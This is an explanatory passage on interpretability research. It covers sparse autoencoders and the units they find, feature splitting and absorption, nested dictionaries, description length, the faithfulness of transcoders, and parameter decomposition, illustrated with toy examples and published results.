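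One dictionary has latents for red, blue, cube and egg, which point along the axes. It rebuilds a red cube by adding (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for cube, so two latents are active, each at strength 1, and the L1 penalty (the sum of the strengths) is 2. The other dictionary has one latent for each object type, pointing at a corner. It rebuilds a red cube with one latent, (0.71, 0.71), at strength √2, so the L1 penalty is √2 (about 1.41).

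Both dictionaries reconstruct all four types perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty separates them, and it is lower for the object types. No other dictionary can have a lower L1 penalty, because the latents' contributions must add up to a path from the origin to the corner, and the shortest path is a straight line of length √2. An SAE trained on this layer would therefore tend to learn object types, even with a sensible sparsity setting, although the network computes with properties.

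Real pictures of the same type also differ from each other: one egg might have a furry surface. Suppose each of the twenty activation vectors has an extra component of length 0.5 in its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Each vector then has length √(1 + 1 + 0.25) = 1.5. A third dictionary, with one latent per picture, now becomes attractive.

| Dictionary | Latents | Active per picture | L1 cost | Squared error | Loss at λ = 0.1 |
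|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Object types | 4 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Single pictures | 20 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.15 |

Adding twenty latents to the property dictionary for the individual details would also remove the error, but it would raise the L1 penalty to 2.5 and give a loss of 0.25. The training objective therefore favours memorising the pictures when there are enough latents.

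### Leaving out one type

The descriptions differ on inputs that the SAE has not seen. Suppose the vectors are again the corners without the extra details, and the SAE's training data contain no blue eggs. Latents for blue and egg are still useful, because the data include blue cubes and red eggs. Adding the two gives (−1, 0) + (0, −1) = (−1, −1), which is exactly the vector for a blue egg.

A dictionary of the three remaining object types can't do this. The entries of each of its directions add up to zero or more, and strengths can't be negative, so no combination of them can produce a blue egg, whose entries add up to −2. The best it can do is leave every latent off, which gives a squared error of 2, the vector's entire squared length. The network would name the blue egg correctly, since it works out colour and shape separately.

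Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of this test in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They generated artificial activation vectors from known factors, withheld some combinations of factors from training, and checked whether a simple classifier could still read one factor from the SAE's latents. SAEs did poorly on the withheld combinations. The activation vectors did contain enough information to identify the factor, because a slower method, which used the true dictionary and searched for the best sparse combination separately for each input, was correct about 97% of the time with anywhere from 50 to 10,000 factors.

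Running the same search with the SAE's own dictionary hardly helped. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore blame the dictionary, in which many directions were far from the true ones. This fits the eggs and cubes example, although they did not show that the wrong directions represented combinations of factors. They also note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from ordinary text, so nobody knows how often SAEs for language models fail in this way.

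### Splitting, absorption and composition

The latents of trained SAEs become more specific as dictionaries grow, an effect called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that responded to base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Feature splitting can reveal a distinction that the network uses, but it can also leave the dictionary without a latent for the general property.

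Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe absorption, in which a general latent survives but stops firing on some of the cases it should cover. They trained SAEs on a small model of children's stories. In a 300-latent dictionary, one latent fired on words such as "she" and "girl" and on names such as Lily and Sue. In a 1,000-latent dictionary, the matching latent no longer fired on Lily or Sue, because each name now had its own latent. Anyone who relied on the general latent would wrongly conclude that the model didn't treat Lily as a female name.

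The other effect is composition, in which a single latent stands for a combination such as "red triangle". The object types in the picture example are compositions. If there are three colours and three shapes, an SAE needs six latents to represent each property separately, but nine to give every combination its own latent. By choosing the size of the dictionary, a researcher may therefore also be choosing whether the latents stand for properties or combinations.

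### The search for canonical units

Researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find the right parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of parts canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no part divides into smaller ones). The paper tests completeness and atomicity with two new methods.

The first method, SAE stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent reduces the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked and is called a novel latent. If the error rises, the stitched SAE now represents the same information twice. The added latent is then called a reconstruction latent, and it replaces its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of being added alongside them. Testing every combination would take too long, so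 the method sorts latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2, latents with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE usually reduced the error.

Leask and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 768 and 1,536 latents and found that 657 latents in the larger one, or 43%, had no close match in the smaller. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. By adding novel latents and swapping the rest, they went step by step from 768 latents to 12,288, and the error fell on average at each stage. The smaller SAEs were therefore incomplete. Even going from 49,152 latents to 98,304 reduced the error, from 1.21 to 1.14, so there was no sign that any SAE was large enough to be complete.

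Stitching also revealed latents in the larger SAE that each resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations of other latents. This was investigated with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the latent directions of another SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of 49,152 directions. For example, a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E.

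In a test of such breakdowns, a language model read descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and tried to pick the latent from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also pointed in similar directions to the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. This is good evidence that many latents in the large dictionary are not atomic. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so its breakdowns leave a lot out. Researchers also have to choose its size and sparsity, and nothing shows that the meta-latents are atomic either.

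Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. Their results concern what SAEs find, which may differ from what a network contains. For example, the hand-built network has a canonical description in terms of colour and shape, but an SAE could easily miss it.

### Do separate training runs find the same latents?

Uniqueness is easier to test, because researchers can train the same SAE twice from different random starting points. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using identical data in an identical order. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42% of them in a small Pythia model, and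 two with 131,000 latents shared 30% in Llama 3 8B. Training longer increased the overlap, but using more latents reduced it.

Training more SAEs kept producing new latents. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of court cases. A single run can therefore miss properties that people would recognise, and even a latent with a clear meaning may not appear in another run.

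In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. They then checked how often each latent had a close match by decoder direction in the other 95 runs. They call a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the runs, as about 52% did, and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%, as about 10% did.

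The unstable latents fired less often than the stable ones, and mostly on surface patterns such as word fragments. Removing them damaged the reconstruction less than removing a quarter as many stable latents. Too little training didn't fully explain the instability, because the unstable share levelled off at about 8% as the training data grew to 10 billion tokens.

The individual unstable latents did not recur across runs, but the subspace they covered did. The main directions of the unstable group in one run also accounted well for the unstable latents in other runs. The suggested explanation is that the SAE reliably finds the same region of activation space but can divide it in many equally good ways, depending on its random initialisation. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data with 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane, to show that this could happen. SAEs recovered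 the other 80 directions in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

The real subspaces were much larger than a plane. By the researchers' measure, the unstable latents covered about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or more than 450, so the overlap between runs is less striking than in the artificial case. They also acknowledge that some unstable latents may arise in other ways. The finding applies to the unstable tenth of the dictionary, since most of the rest recurred as individual latents.

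A latent can recur across runs without being a part that the network uses. With an L1 penalty, a dictionary of the four object types has the lowest penalty for the plain corners, so every successful run would find those types, although the hand-built network computes with colour and shape. If the SAE instead keeps the two strongest latents without penalising their strengths, properties and object types do equally well, and the result can depend on the random start. The trained SAEs show a similar contrast. With an L1 penalty and about as many active latents, only 0.3% of latents were unstable, though the reconstruction was worse. Leask and colleagues likewise found close matches for 94% of latents between penalised SAEs of the same size.

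Stability is still useful for ruling out candidate latents. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random parameters, very few latents were stable, yet automated descriptions of the latents could still score well. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, suggest treating the choice of parts as a hypothesis and testing it against finer and coarser alternatives. If a subspace recurs but its latents do not, the subspace is the better candidate for explaining what the network does.

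### Nested dictionaries

One response to splitting is to train general and specific latents together. Bussmann and colleagues do this with nested dictionaries, which they call Matryoshka SAEs after the Russian dolls. The researcher chooses several sizes, and the SAE has to reconstruct each activation vector using only the latents up to each size. Leaving aside a term that revives inactive latents, the loss is

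loss = Σₘ ‖*h* − *ĥ*ₘ‖²

where *ĥ*ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents and the sum runs over the chosen sizes. The first latents contribute to every reconstruction, so they do best by encoding common, general properties. Later latents can add detail without taking over cases such as "Lily", since the smaller dictionaries would then reconstruct those cases badly.

The method reduced absorption in Gemma 2 2B. Bussmann and colleagues tested latents that should fire on words beginning with a particular letter. With about 40 latents active, the absorption rate was 0.05 in a nested dictionary of 65,536 latents, compared with 0.49 in a standard one. The nested dictionary usually needed one latent per letter instead of three. It reconstructed 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the standard dictionary, and took about 50% longer to train.

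Nesting creates a problem of its own, because the inner dictionaries are small. In *Feature Hedging* (2025), Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso show that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated properties together, which they call hedging. They gave an SAE a single latent and two properties, the second of which appeared only with the first, in a fifth of the cases where the first appeared. The latent pointed mostly towards the first property but also partly towards the second, because getting both slightly wrong gave a lower squared error than ignoring one. Hedging gets worse as a dictionary shrinks, while absorption gets worse as it grows, so nested dictionaries reduce absorption but add some hedging.

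Chanin and colleagues therefore let researchers give the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In Gemma 2 2B, weighting each dictionary about three-quarters as heavily as the next larger one improved several scores, but they doubt that any single setting can balance the two problems for every latent. Bussmann and colleagues found that nesting ten dictionary sizes instead of five reduced absorption slightly, but made the latents harder to describe and the reconstructions less useful to the language model.

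Nesting thus gives researchers several levels of detail at once, but they still choose the levels. Suppose they choose dictionary sizes of 4 and 20 for the twenty pictures. The first four latents must reconstruct the pictures on their own, so the SAE can no longer use its whole dictionary for single pictures. But if each level has an L1 penalty, those four latents will still tend to be object types, because object types incur a smaller penalty than properties. Nesting also doesn't guarantee that the same latents recur across training runs or sparsity levels, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

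### Description length

Another approach replaces sparsity with description length, the number of bits needed to send someone the activation vectors to a given accuracy. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that the best SAE is the one that gives the shortest description. Someone sending a vector has to specify which latents are active and how strongly. For a dictionary of *D* latents, with *B* bits for each strength, this takes at most about

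L0 × (*B* + log₂ *D*) bits

A sparser description needs fewer strengths but usually a larger dictionary, so each active latent takes more bits to identify. For a GPT-2 SAE with 65 of 25,000 latents active and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation vector's 768 entries directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits.

A dictionary at the other extreme has a latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Identifying one latent takes 1,999 bits, so the formula gives a total of about 2,006 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993, which comes from multiplying the two terms instead of adding them.) A dictionary with one latent for each of a billion tokens actually seen needs far fewer, about 37 bits per token. But the sender also has to send the dictionary, and each entry takes as many bits as the original vector, so memorising the data saves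 nothing overall.

Minimising description length can also favour latents for properties where sparsity favours latents for object types. In an example that follows a calculation by Ayonrinde and colleagues, a blue egg is the default and activates no latents. The SAE can use two latents, for red and cube, or three, for red egg, blue cube and red cube. Encoding whether a latent is active takes −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits on average, where *p* is the probability that it is active.

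| Data | Dictionary | Average latents active | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four types equally common | Red, cube | 1 | 2 |
| All four types equally common | Three object types | 0.75 | 2.43 |
| 40% red cubes, 40% blue eggs, 10% each of the others | Red, cube | 1 | 2 |
| 40% red cubes, 40% blue eggs, 10% each of the others | Three object types | 0.6 | 1.91 |

Sparsity favours the object types in both datasets. Description length favours the properties when colour and shape are independent, but the object types when most red things are cubes. The hand-built network is the same in both cases and computes with colour and shape. A short description therefore reveals regularities in the data, which may not be the variables that the network uses.

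The method gave sensible results on pictures of handwritten digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs that reconstructed the pictures equally well. The widest and sparsest had latents that resembled whole memorised digits, and the densest had latents for small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes, which can be reused in different digits. They trained these SAEs on the pictures themselves, so the result does not show that digit-reading networks compute with strokes.

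Researchers who judge dictionaries by description length don't have to choose the dictionary's size or sparsity separately, but they still have to choose how much reconstruction error to tolerate, how to encode the latents and what kinds of dictionary to compare.

### When is a case analysis enough?

Some interpretability researchers have argued that SAEs won't be useful if they only perform case analysis, because a description whose parts differ from the network's will probably generalise differently. But people find case analysis useful even when they know a general rule exists. Software testers, for example, divide a program's possible inputs into classes that should behave alike, then test a few from each. Mathematicians split a proof into cases and deal with each in turn.

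The same approach can make a network easier to check. Suppose someone wants to know whether small changes to a picture could make the network misname the object. If the network's activations differ clearly between the four object types and hardly vary within each one, the tester needs only four investigations, however many pictures there are. But the tester needs evidence that each type is uniform, because if the network responds unusually to furry eggs, testing only smooth ones will miss the problem.

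For memorised facts, the individual case may be the right unit of description. A celebrity's date of birth can't be worked out from their name or career, so a language model that can reproduce many such dates probably has to store them one by one. A latent for a single date could then correspond to something the network uses, and looking for a more general variable would be a mistake.

Case analysis fails when the network follows a rule that extends beyond the listed cases, as with the missing blue egg. The number of cases also grows quickly. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 object types but only 20 property values. A dictionary might similarly list giraffes and other animals one by one while the network uses a few attributes, such as size.

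A list of cases also hides what different interventions have in common. If researchers change the colour entry in the hand-built network from +1 to −1, a red cube becomes a blue cube and a red egg becomes a blue egg. These are the same change when described by properties, but when described by object types they are two switches between different pairs of latents, and someone who has observed the first has no reason to expect the second.

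The best description of a network can change as it trains. Early in training, a list of memorised sums would have described Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network well. Once the network had learned to add, the same list would have predicted thousands of errors that the network no longer made. Researchers could see the change because they knew exactly which sums they had left out of the training data. They rarely know what is missing from a large language model's training data, which makes it harder to tell whether a right answer comes from a rule or from memory.

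## Structure in the activations and variables the network uses

An SAE learns from a layer's activation vectors, but those vectors don't indicate which of their patterns later layers respond to. Some interpretability researchers therefore distinguish "features of the activations" from "features of the model". Features of the activations are whatever helps describe the statistics of the vectors, for instance by letting someone transmit the vectors in fewer bits. Features of the model are the network's computational primitives, the variables around which its computation is organised. One way to look for these primitives is to draw the computation as a graph, with a node for each variable and a line wherever one variable affects another, and to prefer the variables that give the simplest graph.

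The researchers who drew this distinction claim that any method that decomposes each layer's activations in isolation will tend to find features of the activations. They give four reasons.

### Why activations alone can mislead

The data may contain patterns that the network ignores. Suppose a network adds two numbers, *x* and *y*, and *y* happens to equal *x*² in every example. The inputs then lie on a parabola, and an SAE may learn latents for different stretches of it. But the network would add any other pair of numbers equally well, so the parabola is a fact about the data. Ordinary text contains many statistical relationships, and a network of limited size can't use them all, though many will remain in its activations. Explaining the activations completely could therefore be harder than explaining the network. Comparing the SAE with one trained on a random network partially checks whether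 its latents reflect only patterns in the data.

An SAE may also divide a continuous quantity in the wrong places. In GPT-2's earliest activations, for example, SAEs have latents for short stretches of a curve that encodes each token's position in the text. An SAE might divide a similar curve among 500 latents while the network uses 100 directions. The network's directions might be coarser along most of the curve but finer along a few stretches that matter to later layers. The shape of the curve doesn't show which stretches those are.

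The third reason is that sparsity can favour combinations over the properties that later layers read separately, as with the eggs and cubes.

Finally, calculations leave by-products. An MLP can approximate the square of a number between −2 and 2 with four neurons:

*x*² ≈ ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) + 2 ReLU(*x* − 1) + 2 ReLU(−*x* − 1)

The result is exact for whole numbers and off by at most 0.25 between them. The next layer uses only this one weighted sum, but the four activations also vary in other directions. For example, the first neuron's activation minus the second's equals *x*. An SAE could learn latents for *x* that people would find easy to label, although no later layer uses it. A large layer might compute tens of thousands of functions like this, each spread over ten neurons and each with only one direction that later layers use. The other directions would be active on related inputs,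 so they would also look meaningful.

These examples establish that an SAE can go wrong, but not how often it does.

### The network that draws animals

One critic of SAEs illustrated the problem with an imaginary network that draws any animal the user asks for. Its first thirty layers process the request and set fifty variables, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers use geometry to turn those variables into a picture.

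The later layers contain nothing specific to giraffes, and they carry out the same steps whatever the fifty values are. Yet an SAE trained on these layers, using requests for far more than fifty animals, would probably have latents for "giraffe" and "elephant". With a larger dictionary, it might also have one for "fat giraffe". Researchers could easily conclude, wrongly, that the layers compute with a huge number of animal concepts packed into a small space.

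An intervention would reveal the difference. If researchers set the fifty variables to values suitable for a unicorn, the network would draw one, even if the training data contained no unicorns and the first thirty layers could never produce those values. We would have no reason to expect this from a list of animals.

The critic also concluded more generally that good summary variables are often not sparse. A gas always has both a temperature and a volume, and neither determines the other. Likewise, every animal has some size and some furriness, so all fifty variables matter in every drawing. An SAE's sparsity penalty discourages this kind of description.

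A reply in the same discussion was that language models differ from the drawing network because they perform a very large number of tasks, roughly one at a time. The variables for each task are therefore inactive on most text, even if they are all active whenever the task comes up. Giving every task its own dimensions would also be wasteful, because most combinations of these variables make no sense. A model rarely needs to represent the height of an animal it is drawing, the mood of a Latin verb and the state of a computer program at once. Superposition lets the tasks share dimensions, which is why researchers use SAEs.

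A limited dictionary may favour variables over cases when there are many tasks. Suppose there are 100 tasks, each with 50 variables and 1,000 common cases, and the dictionary has 10,000 latents. Using one latent per case would take 100,000 latents, while using one per variable would take 5,000. An SAE that has to cover every task exactly could list the cases for at most five tasks and would have to use variables for the other 95.

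This reply makes the drawing network a less typical example, but it holds only while the dictionary is too small to list every case. With 100,000 latents, the SAE could list every case again, and researchers already train dictionaries of that size. Real models perform many more than 100 tasks, so it is unknown how large a dictionary would have to be to list their cases. An SAE could also save latents in other ways, such as using one latent for several similar animals.

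### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

The attributes are the right variables for the drawing layers. In a second example from the same critic, some circuits use attributes and others use whole animals, so neither set of variables is enough on its own.

A hypothetical language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace of its activations. Fifty perpendicular directions encode attributes such as size and furriness. Each animal also has its own direction, which is a weighted sum of these fifty. Two animal directions typically overlap by only about 1/√50, or 0.14, so projecting onto one animal's direction can distinguish it from the others fairly well. Some circuits project onto the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others project onto an attribute direction, such as furriness, to infer that an animal could trigger allergies. Circuits that deal with houses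 or economies may also use the size direction.

Every variable in this example is a single number that a circuit can read by projection. The example nevertheless violates another common assumption, that the activation vector is the sum of all the variables' contributions. A version with two attributes and one animal shows why. Let size be the direction (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and bear (0.8, 0.6). When the text mentions a bear, the activation vector *h* is (0.8, 0.6), which one can write in two ways:

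*h* = 0.8 × size + 0.6 × furriness
*h* = 1 × bear

Each line accounts for the whole vector, so adding them gives 2*h*, which counts the activation twice. Halving every coefficient corrects the total:

*h* = 0.4 × size + 0.3 × furriness + 0.5 × bear

But the dictionary's coefficients no longer match the values the circuits read. A circuit that projects *h* onto the bear direction gets 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, but the dictionary's bear coefficient is 0.5. In the graph, this circuit would receive 0.5 from the bear node, 0.32 from size and 0.18 from furriness. A circuit that reads size gets 0.8, and the graph would attribute half of that to size and half to the bear. Each circuit reads a single variable, but the graph makes it look as if it combines several.

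The full example has the same problem on a larger scale.

| Nodes in the graph | Main connections to a circuit that reads "elephant" | Connections to a circuit that reads "size" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 animals | 1 | Up to 1,000 |
| 50 attributes | Up to 50 | 1 |
| Both, at half strength | 1, plus up to 50 | 1, plus up to 1,000 |

Few of the 1,000 animals appear in any one text, so only a few of those connections are active at a time. But all of the connections belong in a graph of the whole computation.

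A more flexible description could mix the two sets differently for each input. It might describe an unusually cute rabbit as "rabbit, plus a little extra cuteness". This description is short and natural, but the strength it gives for "cuteness" would still be misleading, because a circuit that reads the cuteness direction responds to the ordinary cuteness of rabbits as well as the extra.

Several people objected that the attributes are the real base units. In this model, an elephant is only a familiar bundle of attributes, and nothing else marks it as an elephant. A true elephant variable would combine freely with any attributes, so a small, pink, furry elephant would remain distinct from a rabbit with the same attributes. One objector added that further training could expose the difference. If the model learned a new attribute, such as the Scrabble score of an animal's name, new circuits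 might include it when they read "elephant" while old circuits did not, so the old and new circuits would have no common elephant variable.

The critic answered that people can call the attributes base units, but some combinations of attributes are still special because circuits read them specifically. A graph made only of attributes does not show this. Every direction is also a combination of neurons, yet few people think this makes neurons the best units for understanding a network. The model can represent a tiny elephant by adding the "tiny" direction to the "elephant" direction, with a little interference, but it can't add many attributes at once. Further training could shift the "elephant" direction in any network, and a good tool should then show the old and new directions as related but separate.

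The critic has the stronger argument if the question is which variables the network uses. A computational primitive has to play a part in the algorithm, but it doesn't have to vary independently of the others. The objection is about how flexibly the model represents elephants, which matters for predicting how it handles unusual elephants. Neither side had evidence that real models are organised this way. The critic guessed that they often are, since there is little reason for different circuits to share one set of variables.

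### Several levels at once

Others accept that an SAE may divide activations into different units than the network uses, but see this as an advantage because it lets researchers study a computation at several levels of abstraction. They can often still work out the network's own level from downstream effects. For example, if an SAE has a latent for each type of red object, the combined effects of those latents on a later step include the effect of red.

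The critics replied that the same argument would justify using neurons, which describe a layer's state without reconstruction error, and that the whole purpose of a decomposition is to work out from later computations which combinations matter. In response, a defender of SAEs pointed out that knowing which familiar concepts a layer contains is far better than not knowing what it contains, even without knowing how the network organises them.

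That is a good reason to use SAEs to find out what information is present. In the drawing network, a "giraffe" latent would be a convenient way to monitor what users ask for. It would mislead only someone who thought it was a step in the drawing and so expected the network to be unable to draw a unicorn.

### Transcoders that compute differently

If activations don't show what a network does with them, researchers can try to model the computation directly with a transcoder. However, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, points out that a transcoder can produce the right outputs by a different mechanism from the network's. SAEs don't carry this risk because they model only the activations, although an SAE that reconstructs activations well may still describe them awkwardly.

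Olah's example is a network that receives a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

*y*ᵢ = ReLU(*x*ᵢ) + ReLU(−*x*ᵢ)

Most of the numbers in each list are zero, and the rest are random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such lists easily learns the network's own solution, with one latent for the positive values of each number and another for the negative values. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical. In the repeated example, *p*, the first three numbers are 1 and the rest are 0. The transcoder now learned an additional latent that contributes

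*p* × ReLU(λ *p*·*x* − *b*)

The product *p*·*x* is the sum of the first three numbers, so with suitable values of λ and *b* the latent fires when all three are high and supplies all three answers. The ordinary latents for those numbers shifted so that they no longer fired on *p*. The transcoder therefore uses one latent instead of three on a common input, which lowers the sparsity penalty. But the network itself did not process *p* differently from other inputs. Such latents appeared only when the data contained repetition and the training rewarded sparsity, and they became more pronounced as the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity reward increased.

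The difference is visible in how the outputs respond to small changes. In the network, nudging the first number changes only the first output. Near *p*, nudging it in the transcoder changes the first three. A table of all such responses is called a Jacobian, and Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians:

‖*J*(MLP) − *J*(transcoder)‖²

This largely removed the memorised latent, but the ordinary latents remained slightly distorted. Olah doesn't regard it as a complete solution. A transcoder could adjust its responses to small changes without adopting the right mechanism. An exact match might also be undesirable in real networks, because superposition adds small responses that an explanation should leave out.

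Cross-layer transcoders can also skip a step that the original network performs. In another toy experiment, researchers built a network by hand to calculate whether exactly one of *a* and *b* is true and exactly one of *c* and *d* is true. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder learned to reproduce the network's outputs for all 16 inputs without using any latents in the second layer. Its eight first-layer latents worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer. The original network stops working when the connection between its layers is blocked, so it does depend on the second step.

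The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because an active latent can write to a later layer with little or no added penalty, whereas activating another latent there increases it. The researchers found signs of the same effect in Gemma 2 2B. In its cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the influence on the model's prediction came from the first two layers, while in transcoders for individual layers the influence was spread evenly across the network. This is only indirect evidence, since nobody knows the true circuits in Gemma.

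### Decomposing the parameters

Some researchers who had criticised activation-based methods proposed decomposing the parameters instead, because training stores a network's algorithm in them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat all of a network's parameters as one vector and try to write it as a sum of components, each carrying out one step of the algorithm.

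The simplest possible component of a weight matrix reads one direction, *v*, and writes another, *u*. Given an activation vector *h*, it produces

*u* (*v*·*h*)

A matrix of this kind has rank one. In the example with 1,000 animals, one component could read the elephant direction and another the size direction. The method requires only that the components add up to the parameters, so the directions they read need not add up to the activation vector. The method could therefore find both kinds of variable without counting anything twice.

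Braun and colleagues also use the components to define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. By this definition, "cat or car" is a feature only if the network has a mechanism dedicated to that combination.

Their attribution-based method looks for components that sum to the original parameters. As few components as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple, which in practice means low rank. For each batch of inputs, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the components that have the largest estimates and trains them to reproduce the original output. A penalty discourages components from using more directions or layers than necessary.

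This worked on small networks with known answers, but it was expensive, because each component could be as large as the whole network. It was also sensitive to the number of components that the researchers chose to keep. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed a cheaper method that doesn't require this choice:

1. Write each weight matrix *W* as a sum of rank-one subcomponents, *W* ≈ Σ *u*꜀*v*꜀ᵀ. There may be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.
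2. Train small auxiliary networks to predict each subcomponent's causal importance for the current input, a number *g* from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a random number between *g* and 1. If *g* is 1, the subcomponent stays as it is. If *g* is 0, it may keep any share of its strength or none.
4. Train the subcomponents and the predictions so that the output stays the same, while penalising high values of *g*.

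The two methods gave the following results on toy networks.

| Network | Attribution-based method | Stochastic method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 properties in 2 dimensions, and 40 in 10 | One component per property, with nearly exact directions but lengths 7% to 11% too short | One subcomponent per property, with lengths correct to about 1% |
| The same, with an extra layer that copies its input | Failed | One subcomponent per property, plus one per dimension for the copying |
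| 100 functions computed by 50 neurons | 100 components, some partly mixed | 100 subcomponents for the MLP's input weights, and effectively one 50-dimensional component for its output weights |
| A similar task with neurons spread over several layers | Components spanned two layers, with more mixing | Components spanned two or three layers |

In the third row, two methods gave different results for the same network. The earlier, attribution-based method split the MLP's output weights into about 100 components, one for each function. The stochastic method found that these weights work as a single unit, which carries the MLP's whole output back to the residual stream. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey blame the earlier result on a poor choice of how many components to keep. A setting of the method therefore affected how many parts it found, even though the right answer was supposed to be known.

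The copying layer cannot be split into subcomponents in a unique way. In two dimensions, copying means multiplying by the identity matrix, and the two subcomponents can read and write along any pair of perpendicular directions and still add up to that matrix. The individual subcomponents are therefore arbitrary, and only their sum is a candidate for a part of the algorithm.

### From toy networks to a language model

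*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) is part of a line of work that extended these methods to transformers, identified the circuit a toy transformer uses to continue repeated sequences, and decomposed one layer of GPT-2. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues then decomposed all the weight matrices in the four layers of a small language model with 67 million parameters.

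The main change was to replace some of the random numbers with adversarial ones, chosen by an optimiser to do as much damage as possible. Suppose two subcomponents have equal and opposite effects on the output. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both would seem unimportant in a weak test, even though removing either one alone would change the output. With thousands of subcomponents, random numbers may miss the most damaging combinations.

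This strictness also rules out a kind of memorisation that uses a separate component for each training example. Each component would reproduce the network's output on its own example and count as unimportant on all others, so using only the relevant component would give perfect results. But the test also switches unimportant components partly back on, which would ruin the output.

The method found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which 205 were important at a typical position in the text. One in an attention layer responds to the word "it", and another to forms of "to be". Together they help detect phrases such as "it is". Another pair makes the model attend to recent words. Its effect extends across several attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, so someone studying one head at a time would see only part of it.

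The number of subcomponents the decomposition used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count, when the researchers varied its capacity over an eightfold range. SAE and transcoder dictionaries, by contrast, keep growing when allowed more parts. In the same language model, the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size. The stable number of subcomponents makes it less likely that the method is merely listing cases, but it doesn't prove that the parts are the right ones.

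Other results show that the method is still limited. The original model had a prediction error of 2.71. Keeping only the important subcomponents raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training. The decomposition also withstood 20 steps of adversarial optimisation fairly well but failed badly at 160, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great deal.

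Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their method with transcoders. Their method had a lower prediction error for the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when they trained the methods for the same objectives. To test its practical use, they edited one subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter "o". The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, even though they had picked a task that suited their method.

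*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) later developed a targeted form of parameter decomposition. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied a different version to Qwen-3-8B, a much larger language model. They argue that the parameters alone allow more than one decomposition, and they narrow the choice by tying each component to the representations it reads or writes. Their method therefore depends on activations again, so mistakes in identifying those representations could carry over to the components.

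### Choices that remain

Researchers who decompose parameters still make choices that affect the level of detail, even though they don't have to fix it by choosing a dictionary size. The most basic choice is how to measure simplicity. Both early methods and their successor rely on the rank of individual weight matrices, so a computation spread over three layers can look more complex than the same computation in one. Bushnaq and colleagues also penalise subcomponents that are important too often, because a single rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated jobs. They regard these measures as proxies for the simplicity of the computation, which they have no general way to define.

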